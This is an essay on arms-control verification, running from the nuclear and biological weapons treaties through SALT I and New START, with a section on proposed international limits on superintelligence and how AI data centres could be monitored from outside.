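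Some governments were more cautious than this sequence suggests. West Germany and Japan accepted the limit in principle when they signed the treaty, in 1969 and 1970 respectively, but did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976. Both had large nuclear industries, so they waited to make the limit legally binding until they had a good idea of what inspections would involve.

Goldschmidt found it ironic that by 1986 127 states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and done what his 1948 statement had called unrealistic. The Soviet proposals of 1947 were more demanding in one respect, because they covered uranium mines, which safeguards under the treaty do not. But the Soviet plan was weaker than this comparison suggests. Treaty members had committed to inspections by a deadline, and most had no bombs to destroy. Gromyko was asking the United States, then the only nuclear power, to disarm before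 anyone had agreed on the inspectorate.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the suspect might have a veto. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. This is a clear example of the danger Hickerson described in 1949, when he warned that an unchecked ban would favour an aggressor.

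In 1995 members began negotiating an additional agreement, called a protocol, that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and factories and admit international inspectors. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text. The US government rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would do little to catch a cheater and could expose commercial secrets and research on defences against biological attack. The talks collapsed 29 years after the parties had settled the limit.

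CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) nevertheless credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many feared. The Convention's effect is hard to measure, because many armed forces also doubted that the weapons were useful. A ban without verification can still influence governments that have little wish to cheat, but this one gave little protection against the Soviet government, which wanted to cheat.

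### Why only one treaty acquired inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both settled the limit first, so the order cannot explain why only the Non-Proliferation Treaty acquired inspectors. Part of the reason is that it required states that joined to negotiate safeguards, and a state that refused would have been breaking the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention did not require states to accept inspectors, so the United States broke no obligation when it rejected the inspection protocol.

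The 1970 committee could also adapt working methods from the IAEA, which had existed since 1957 and was already inspecting some nuclear plants. The negotiators of the biological protocol, by contrast, had to design an organisation as well as its rules.

Nuclear material is also easier to check than biological material. A bomb requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and can be weighed. If 20 kilograms arrive at a plant and inspectors can account for only 12, they know to ask about the other 8. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory could destroy nearly all of its stock before a visit and grow more afterwards. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and an inspector may be unable to tell which it is for without knowing what the staff intend.

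Perhaps the most important difference is who had to accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted other countries inspected for nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require either of them to accept safeguards. The biological protocol would have applied to American laboratories and drug companies as well as everyone else's. Settling the limit first seems to work best when powerful governments want the inspections and other countries bear most of the burden. Rivals negotiating as equals can't count on those conditions, but they can still copy the deadline.

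### The biological talks in late 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are trying again through a working group they set up in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening it. Compliance and verification are among the group's seven subjects. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a result. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It held two more sessions in February and August 2026.

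At the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. This figure overstates how close they are to an agreement, because even the formally agreed paragraphs are provisional and lapse if the whole report fails. On the first day, delegations objected in the formal meeting to passages they had already accepted informally, and the chairman sent everyone home early to decide "if they want to be serious".

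The verification dispute is about what a further working group would discuss and whether any arrangements it considered could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", while India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. By the last day, delegates had agreed on almost the whole list of topics. A successful report would therefore lead to more talks about verification, but not to inspections.

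The members accepted the ban more than half a century ago and still have not agreed on how to check compliance. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a conference of all the members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

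### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

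The statement has no verification plan. Its case for settling the limit first is that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to build the technology. The prohibition would stay in place even if people spent ten years disagreeing about whether superintelligence is safe, whereas companies could keep developing AI during those years if the limit had to wait for adequate verification. But a prohibition without verification would restrain only those who obeyed it, as the ban on biological weapons did.

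The definition would also be hard for inspectors to apply, because they cannot visit a data centre and see whether a half-trained model will eventually outperform all humans. To make the prohibition checkable, negotiators would have to restate it as a limit on something inspectors can observe, such as the computing power used for training.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attempts this translation. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the draft in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, well below common estimates of what it took to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The parties would track AI chips, check how their owners used them, and prohibit research that made the agreement harder to verify.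 Because the parties do not trust each other, the draft puts verification in the same agreement as the limits. That makes it closer to Baruch's single treaty than to Gromyko's separate ban. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is closer to the order this section describes. Countries would first create national laws and institutions intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build an international system to keep rivalry between states from undermining those national measures. Governments could begin without waiting for a treaty, but each would have to restrain its own companies before it could reliably check other countries' companies.

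Governments have struggled to agree even on the principle of a narrower ban. Seven countries proposed in 2026 that UN talks in Geneva begin negotiating rules on weapons that can kill without human control. The conference agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and the consensus rule allowed either country to block an agreement alone. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year.

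## The case for limiting only what each side can see for itself

Arden and Belmar may be able to avoid the argument over inspectors. Suppose their drones can take off only from steel ramps 60 metres long, which stand in the open, and each government's satellites can count the other's ramps. They could cap the ramps at 40 each and set no limit on the drones themselves. Neither would have to let anyone into a factory, so they wouldn't need to decide whether inspectors or limits came first.

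Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this a closed deal because each side stays closed to the other's inspectors. Such a deal can hold if each government would notice cheating in time to respond before the cheater gained much. If Belmar needs six months to build a ramp and Arden would spot the work within a few weeks, Belmar has little reason to try.

### Battleships in open yards

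Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy made a deal of this kind at Washington in 1922. They capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers, and the size and guns of each ship. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships, though France and Italy did not accept all of them. Neither treaty provided for inspections.

Governments thought they could limit warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where dockworkers, reporters and spies could see it. According to the British records that Coe and Vaynman quote, the Admiralty expected to learn of any new battleship or submarine before long. A French delegate agreed that it was hard to lay a keel without the world knowing. Spies could not tell whether a finished ship was slightly over its permitted weight, but the Admiralty thought it would notice a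 large excess. If Britain discovered a forbidden hull half built, it would have time to start one of its own.

The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify which parts of the industry were civilian. A country with conscription could call up trained men who had gone back to ordinary jobs. Inspectors might have solved these problems, as Allied inspectors had in defeated Germany, but Britain did not want foreigners to see how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

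Visibility made the naval treaties possible, but it was probably not the only reason governments began with ships. Cost may explain more of the choice than a wish to limit weapons suited to attack, which some historians have suggested as the motive. Battleships were extremely expensive, and finance ministers had a special reason to want fewer of them. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of the other motive in the conference transcripts or in British and American internal papers. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

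### From the failed freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed to the Soviet Union that both countries freeze their long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. It also had fewer weapons, so a freeze would have kept it at a disadvantage. American officials had their own doubts about the proposal, because they feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about the design of American warheads.

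On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that required no inspections, both negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years. Under it, neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. According to the text published by NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear dangers, each side could keep the submarine launchers it had in service or under construction, and could add more only to replace older launchers.

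The negotiators succeeded partly by counting launchers instead of missiles. The 1964 proposal had focused on missiles, which can be hidden in a shed. A missile silo is a large hole lined with concrete, and satellites can photograph it being dug. The Interim Agreement therefore capped silos and submarine launchers, much as Arden and Belmar might cap ramps.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme and military missiles, so a clear photograph of a rocket on a pad did not reveal its purpose. By about 1970 the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two explanations are compatible, since a sharper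 photograph helps only if the object in it has one likely use. But satellites had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, so picture quality alone can't explain the change.

SALT I needed satellites, but it also needed two governments that were ready to stop at roughly the levels they had reached. *The Faces of Verification*, a 1977 conference paper by Robert Perry of the RAND Corporation, reports that some American arms control specialists argued as early as 1965 that the United States could verify limits on launchers without inspections. By the second half of 1968 the government was privately willing to do so, but it kept demanding inspections in public until 1970. The Soviet Union had by then built enough missiles that a freeze would no longer leave it far behind.

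### Promises not to hide

A deal that depends on satellites fails if the other side blinds them or covers everything they are meant to observe. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side would check compliance with its own "national technical means", in a manner consistent with international law. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded verification by them. The Interim Agreement had the same clauses.

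Under such rules, Arden could not jam Belmar's satellites, and Belmar could not drape canvas over its ramps to hide them. The rule against concealment is useful because Arden need not prove what is under the canvas, since Belmar breaks its promise by putting the canvas up, even if there is no extra ramp beneath it.

The rule exempted existing practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a yard that already assembled submarines indoors could continue to do so. Perry reports that by 1977 many Americans thought the Soviet Union was taking unfair advantage of this exemption. Either government could take complaints about such conduct, or about accidental interference with its satellites, to the treaty's joint commission.

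These clauses gave satellite reconnaissance the legal standing it had lacked. Soviet spokesmen were still calling it unlawful in 1960. But the two governments did not define "national technical means". Soviet negotiators said informally that flights by the American U-2 spy plane had been espionage. They did not explain whether they objected to an aircraft in their airspace or to the detail in its photographs, and the American delegation did not press them. Perry worried that Moscow might later reclassify some satellites as espionage and claim a right to interfere with them. A precise definition would have removed that danger, but it would probably also have required each government to reveal what its satellites could do.

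The negotiators wrote some of the limits so that satellites could check them. A large radar that gives early warning of a missile attack can resemble one that guides interceptors. The two sides agreed to build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their own territory, facing outward, rather than try to establish each radar's purpose. A satellite can photograph where a radar stands and which way it faces.

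### Which technologies suit this approach

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain more generally why some weapons are easier to limit than others. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and rated each on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship's heavy armour and large guns, for example, make it easy to tell from a cargo ship. If an outsider can't tell the uses apart, detecting a violation requires much closer observation.

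Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it affects how much an inspector might learn by accident. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or its car industry, but one at a drone factory may learn about batteries, cameras and engines that the host uses in dozens of other products.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
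|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, artillery: agreement possible through outside observation or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: needs intrusive inspections, but states can often tolerate them | Biotechnology since 1953, recent drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970: agreements nearly always fail |

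Missile silos suit a closed deal because they have one purpose and few other secrets surround them. Biotechnology has neither advantage, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and companies across the economy use it. Satellites reveal almost nothing about such work. Recent drones pose the same problems, so Arden and Belmar were lucky to have a ramp they could count.

These ratings require judgement. Vaynman and Volpe class aircraft among the technologies whose military use is easy to recognise, but the American officials who refused to limit aircraft between the wars thought it was hard to recognise. The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case for the theory, since governments did agree to ban weapons based on a technology in the worst category. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support because it had no effective verification. That is reasonable if the theory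 predicts whether governments can check an agreement, but less so if it predicts whether they will sign one.

### What the limits leave out

Now suppose Belmar's engineers redesign the ramp to launch four drones a minute instead of one. Belmar still has 40 ramps and is keeping the agreement, but it can launch four times as many drones in the same time. Arden can still count the ramps by satellite as reliably as before, but the count is much less useful.

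At the time of SALT I, both superpowers were developing missiles that could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The Interim Agreement capped launchers but allowed each side to modernise the missiles inside them, so a silo holding a missile with three warheads still counted as one launcher. Perry called "nonexistent" the ability of satellites and other national technical means to detect the replacement of a single warhead by several. Inspectors could have looked under the nose cones, but he doubted that the Americans would have let Soviet inspectors do that in American silos. In the few years after the agreement, the number of warheads rose steeply on both sides.

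The naval treaties had a similar effect. In 1922 the powers limited each cruiser, a warship smaller than a battleship, to 10,000 tons, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Navies then competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size, which is one reason governments met again in London in 1930. Still, Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaties reduced spending on large warships for over a decade, though other kinds of arming continued.

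Visible objects can also be ambiguous. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that favoured a harder line towards Moscow, discusses complaints that the Soviet Union had dug new silos after the cut-off date. The silos were for launch control facilities. Satellites could count the holes, but it took further evidence to show that they did not contain missiles.

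Governments can make such evidence easier to collect without admitting inspectors. Press reports cited by Perry described a Soviet commitment to display the special equipment for handling multiple warheads beside the silos that held them, so that American satellites could photograph it. This works only while the watched government cooperates, so the other side is not verifying the deal entirely on its own.

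By 1977 the weapons were becoming harder to see. A designer could greatly extend a cruise missile's range by adding 15 or 20 centimetres to its body to hold more fuel, and Perry thought no feasible inspection could reliably establish the range. Missiles on trucks could move between satellite passes. He thought outsiders might be able to verify a complete ban on mobile intercontinental missiles, but probably not a cap, because a cap would require them to find and count every missile. He also warned that slow, ambiguous evidence could leave the United States unable to respond in time. A government that publicly accuses the other side may have to reveal how it found out, and could lose the source as a result.

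### AI data centres from the outside

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall into the worst category. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike until someone examines their inner workings, and states will hesitate to allow that because so many products and weapons will use AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit harmful behaviour, whose effects others can observe, instead of the technology. With this approach, they acknowledge, nobody can respond until the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a small cyber attack, but it is a poor safeguard against an AI system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

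Data centres are much easier to see than the software they run. A satellite can photograph a large data centre's halls, cooling equipment, electrical substation and any power plant beside it. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment sets a rough ceiling on the site's computing. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 200 megawatts can run about 100,000 chips. In late 2025, the research institute Epoch AI began publishing estimates for some of the largest American sites, using satellite images, building permits and company statements.

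Outsiders can sometimes correct what a company tells the authorities. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, commissioned aerial photographs of the data centre Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis. The photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for 15. Thermal images later showed that most of the turbines were giving off heat, which suggested they were running.

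Chip sales provide another estimate. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, and a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make most of the world's advanced chips. Analysts can therefore estimate the world total fairly well. They have more trouble estimating how many chips are in a particular country, because resellers move them across borders and an AI chip is small enough to fit in a suitcase. American prosecutors have brought several cases over chips smuggled to China.

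None of these methods reveals what the chips are doing. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. During a large training run, thousands of chips start and pause together, which can cause swings in electricity demand. The local power company might notice these swings, but a foreign government can't normally read that meter, and the operator can smooth them with batteries. A rival would need a spy or some form of cooperative monitoring to learn what a data centre is being used for.

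Outside observation would also reveal more about the United States than about China. Many of the best clues about American data centres come from planning documents, local reporting and company accounts, and China publishes less of this material. The Americans faced the same imbalance in SALT I, because the Soviet Union was a more closed society than the United States.

If the two governments wanted a closed deal anyway, they could cap the number or electrical capacity of very large data centres. The cap would cover both military and civilian computing, so they would not have to tell the two apart, but it would also restrict hospitals, banks and scientists who had nothing to do with the danger. Developers could respond by linking many smaller sites below the threshold or by training more efficiently. A company that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the calculations could do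 ten times as much training under the cap, and satellite images would show no change.

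## The case that verification is rarely the real obstacle

In the launcher talks of the late 1960s, the American government kept demanding inspections in public for about two years after privately deciding it could do without them. Washington had another way to check, so something else kept the two superpowers apart in those years. Some scholars think this is usual, and that governments argue about inspectors when they are really divided over something else, though these scholars disagree about what.

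### Who decides what is good enough

Suppose Arden's engineers report that the proposed inspections would have a 90% chance of finding a secret assembly line in Belmar. A legislator in Arden who expects Belmar to cheat at the first chance will worry about the 10% chance that inspectors miss it. A colleague who thinks the arms race is the greater danger will consider a 90% chance of detection an excellent deterrent. Better instruments might raise the figure to 95%, but both legislators would probably still vote the same way.

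Nancy Gallagher, an American political scientist, argues in The Politics of Verification (1999) that domestic politics, rather than instruments, determines what verification counts as adequate. Domestic politics has a lot of influence in the United States because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one, even for different reasons. Senators who want a better treaty and senators who want none can join in objecting that the inspections are too weak.

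Perkovich's *No Losers*, a paper on the future of nuclear arms control, also treats domestic politics as the main obstacle. Leaders who expect a compromise with a rival to hurt them more at home than it helps them will not negotiate limits. American presidents usually need their generals' endorsement too, and they tend to win it by funding weapons that the treaty doesn't restrict. Some proposals are aimed at a domestic audience from the start. In 1981 Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose eliminating intermediate-range missiles, partly because Congress was more likely to fund new weapons if the administration seemed to be pursuing arms control. Six years later Gorbachev's government surprised Washington by agreeing.

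That outcome is hard to explain by domestic politics alone, since a proposal with such an origin became a treaty with unusually thorough inspections. A domestic explanation may also be hard to disprove, because somebody at home will have wanted whatever standard of verification a government adopts. Gallagher's argument is therefore most useful where analysts can use it to identify in advance whose votes a negotiator needs and what would win them.

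### Available when least needed

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, made a more sweeping objection in House of Cards (1992). He argued that states need arms control when they might fight each other, but that the same hostility stops them from agreeing to it. Friendly states can agree easily but gain little. Britain and France, for example, would be no safer if they inspected each other's missile submarines. If Gray is right, verification hardly matters, because the states that need it will not reach an agreement to verify.

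Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. Their main example of a bad time is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which grew out of Perle's proposal. The treaty is a less convincing example than they suggest, because the talks opened in 1981 but the Soviet delegation walked out in late 1983, when relations were at their worst, and the two sides signed only after Gorbachev had been in power for more than two years.

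A better answer to Gray's paradox comes from the agreements that European states made around the end of the Cold War to exchange military information and observe each other's exercises. Governments negotiated these while relations were good, and Egel and Vaynman find that the agreements kept reducing military risks after relations with Russia soured. The paradox is strongest if a treaty is useful only in the year it is signed, but Arden and Belmar could sign during a friendly decade and need the inspections in the next one.

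### Why a lasting agreement is hard to reach

Bargaining theorists look at the terms of the deal. In the simplest case, there are no terms that both sides prefer to competition. If Arden can build drones at half Belmar's cost and expects to profit from being ahead, it may prefer the race to any cap Belmar would sign. Political scientists call this deadlock, and perfect inspection would not resolve it. Matthew Evangelista interprets the American government's position in the 1950s this way. Most officials doubted that they could verify an agreement with Moscow, but they also thought a buildup would serve the United States better than any agreement they could get.

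Less obviously, two sides may fail to make a deal that would benefit both. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that there is nearly always more than one way to write an agreement. The parties must first settle on a version, then keep to it even when cheating would benefit them. Earlier theorists had concentrated on the problem of cheating. Fearon showed that when the parties expect to deal with each other far into the future, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach.

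The drone cap could be written in two versions, one slightly better for Arden and the other slightly better for Belmar. Each government values its preferred version at $1 million a year more than the other. Racing leaves each government $5 million a year worse off than the version it likes less, so both would rather sign either version than keep racing.

After they sign, Belmar has reason not to cheat because it expects Arden to notice and start racing again. Belmar would lose little from that if the agreement had only a few months left, but a great deal if it had thirty years left, so a long agreement is easier to enforce.

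But the same thirty-year term gives each government more reason to hold out for better terms. Under a two-year agreement, the better version is worth $2 million to Arden, but holding out for a year would lose it $5 million, so it should sign. Under a thirty-year agreement, the better version is worth $30 million, and holding out for a year is a sensible gamble if Arden thinks the chance that Belmar will give way in that time is above one in six. Belmar's officials make the same calculation, so both governments wait.

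Fearon's model expresses this with a discount rate, *r*, which is low when a government cares almost as much about future years as about this one. A deal worth *z* a year to a state is enforceable for that state if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

where Δ is the time a violation goes undetected, *a* is the yearly gain from cheating while the other side complies, and *c* is the yearly cost of having no cooperation. The condition must hold for both states. A low *r* makes it easier to meet, and so does good monitoring, which shortens Δ.

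Now take two enforceable deals, worth *x* and *y* to the first state on a scale from 0 to 1, with *x* the larger. The second state gets whatever is left of the 1. If they do not settle at once, the average wait for an agreement is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' costs of going without one. Here a low *r* lengthens the wait. With *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and costs of 5 each, the wait averages one year at a discount rate of 10% and ten years at 1%. Cheaper competition lengthens it too. If the costs fall from 5 to 1, the average at 10% goes from one year to five.

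Better inspections can therefore make negotiations harder in one respect. Arden and Belmar have no reason to fight over which version of the cap they get until inspectors can enforce both.

From outside, this stall can easily look like a dispute over inspectors. Neither government wants to announce that it is waiting for the other to give in, while asking for more inspections sounds responsible at home and abroad. The number of visits is also easy to leave unsettled for years. Inspection clauses are part of the bargain too, since the same rule may hurt Belmar more than Arden. Fearon observes that American military objections to monitoring under SALT I were often "just acceptable cover for not liking the terms of the deal". The harder questions were which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

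He finds the reasoning for holding out in a June 1955 memo by US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. The next month Eisenhower offered Open Skies. Dulles supported the offer as a way to divert public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race it was doing well in.

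Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, but real negotiators can usually find a compromise between two positions. Models that allow any compromise tend to predict immediate agreement when each side knows how badly the other needs a deal. They can still predict long delays when the sides are unsure, because each may wait to show that it can hold out. Fearon also had no good measure of how much particular leaders valued the future, so he used a rough test, comparing agreements by how long the parties expected them to last.

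Fearon's argument also gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that verification is rarely the obstacle. Governments seldom negotiate seriously when they expect cheating to go undetected. A historian who studies negotiations will therefore find plenty of haggling over terms but miss the agreements that nobody attempted because they looked impossible to check. The nuclear test ban shows the kind of obstacle such a historian might overlook. For six years the superpowers failed to agree on a complete ban, and Fearon names the number and conduct of inspections as the main sticking points. In the summer of 1963 they took only weeks to agree on a partial ban, which covered the tests each could detect without entering the other's territory.

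### When rivals negotiate at all

If some disputes over inspection hide a reluctance to agree, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* may help explain when that reluctance weakens. She argues that arms control agreements become more likely when one side's domestic politics turn volatile, through a change of leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest, and its rival becomes less sure what to expect. Her data cover about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

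Greater uncertainty about a rival can make an agreement more likely, even though uncertainty is usually blamed for conflict. If Arden's government is 90% sure that Belmar would cheat, it has no reason to negotiate. If Belmar's long-serving president then falls, Arden's estimate might drop to 60%. Arden would still think Belmar was likely to cheat, but the possible gains may now justify the risk if inspections are strict. Vaynman calls this risking. In the other case, hedging, Arden starts out 90% sure that Belmar will show restraint, so it sees no need for a treaty. When a political upheaval makes Arden less confident, it wants a written agreement, but periodic reports may be enough to verify it.

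Vaynman's book opens in a Miami hotel in September 1987, where American officials briefed Reagan on the unfinished INF treaty. Verification was at the top of their list, and they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to accept limits. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out how a scandal and a lost midterm election would affect Reagan. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

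That explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one: Gorbachev may have made agreement more likely because he wanted it, whatever Washington believed about him. Vaynman replies that observers at the time are usually bad at judging what a new leader wants, and she tests the wider pattern statistically as well as in individual cases. Her theory also gives verification a larger role than Gallagher or Gray would. She argues that domestic upheaval creates the opportunity for agreement, but that a government on the risking path will not take it without intrusive monitoring.

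### New START as a test

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, is a test case for all of these arguments. The two governments signed it in 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Up to eight could be at sites with only undeployed equipment. The governments also exchanged full declarations of their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. They completed 328 inspections, which continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

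In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, although inspections had not resumed. They still had declarations, notifications and satellites, but evidently neither government thought a year without inspections was a reason to let the treaty's limits lapse.

The United States wanted to resume New START inspections in August 2022, six months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions would keep its own inspectors from reaching American bases. It then postponed a November meeting of the treaty's joint commission. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them, and said that British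 and French weapons should count too. Russia stopped sending declarations but promised to stay within the treaty's caps. The United States began withholding its own data in response.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's caps for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same, but he did not offer inspections. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but no formal agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

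Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Beijing has long said the United States and Russia should first cut their arsenals substantially. They have more than 5,000 warheads each, and China has an estimated 600 or more. China and Russia also object to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. According to ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025), they complained in a joint statement in May 2025 that the plan denied any link between limits on offensive and on defensive weapons. GDN Online reports that in another joint statement a year later, they criticised Washington for letting the treaty lapse.

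Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that they set no deadline or negotiating format and did not commit to a treaty. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, a goal that is no closer now than when Gromyko proposed it. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

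The three governments have been arguing in public about who should cut first and whether missile defences belong in the bargain. That supports the bargaining theorists, and the three rivals' force requirements may even produce a deadlock. Perkovich reports that the United States feels it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and to defeat both if deterrence fails. In its crudest form, that means an American arsenal as large as the other two combined. If Russia also insists on equality with the United States, China can have no weapons at all. Planners do not count this crudely, but no inspection system would make those demands compatible.

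Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that leaders are in no hurry because they do not see much harm in going without an agreement. Nothing since the Cold War has frightened them as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. In Fearon's formula, the less harm the parties expect from having no agreement, the longer they wait to make one. Weisiger adds that Russian officials who want arms control have to overcome colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine.

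Putin's offer of one more year fits Fearon's model less well. So short an agreement left little to bargain over, so Washington should have accepted quickly if it gained anything from the caps. Perhaps it wanted to be free to build up against China, in which case the two sides were deadlocked, or it thought a promise without inspections was worth too little. Vaynman's theory has a similar difficulty. Trump's return to office in 2025 should have made Moscow less certain about American intentions and readier to take a risk under strict monitoring. Moscow instead proposed limits with no inspections, although one case cannot refute a claim about averages.

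Gray would point out that New START began during a thaw and broke down in the worst crisis since the Cold War. But Russia admitted American inspectors for six years after annexing Crimea, longer than his paradox would lead us to expect.

### Telling the explanations apart

Coe and Vaynman, whose model treats access as a danger in itself, have a reply to those who blame domestic politics. Opponents can defeat an agreement by attacking its inspections because inspections do expose things a rival could use. If access were harmless, the attack would persuade few people.

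Officials have acknowledged this in private, where they had less need for a respectable excuse. In February 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz told a White House meeting that the United States would have to weigh how intrusive its required inspections were against their effect on its own security. Khrushchev explained the Soviet worry about inspectors to an American envoy, Averell Harriman, by comparing an inspector to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese.

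Cases in which the danger of access changed but the politics did not, or the reverse, could help separate the two explanations. The danger was probably real if objections fade once a rival can check from outside, and probably an excuse if the same people find new objections. The early evidence is mixed. American senators had demanded inspections for a complete test ban, and in 1963 the Senate approved the partial ban, which needed none, by 80 votes to 19. But the partial ban also restricted both sides less, because it let them keep testing underground. In the launcher talks, public demands for inspections continued after inspections were no longer needed.

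The Soviet Union in the mid-1980s is closer to a case where only politics changed. Egel and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders had guarded their military sites partly because they feared American attack and partly because they thought openness would make their own citizens doubt the system. Under Gorbachev, the leadership decided it needed less secrecy, and its position on intrusive inspections shifted. American missiles were no less dangerous than before, but satellites had already made secrecy less valuable, so politics was not the only thing that had changed.

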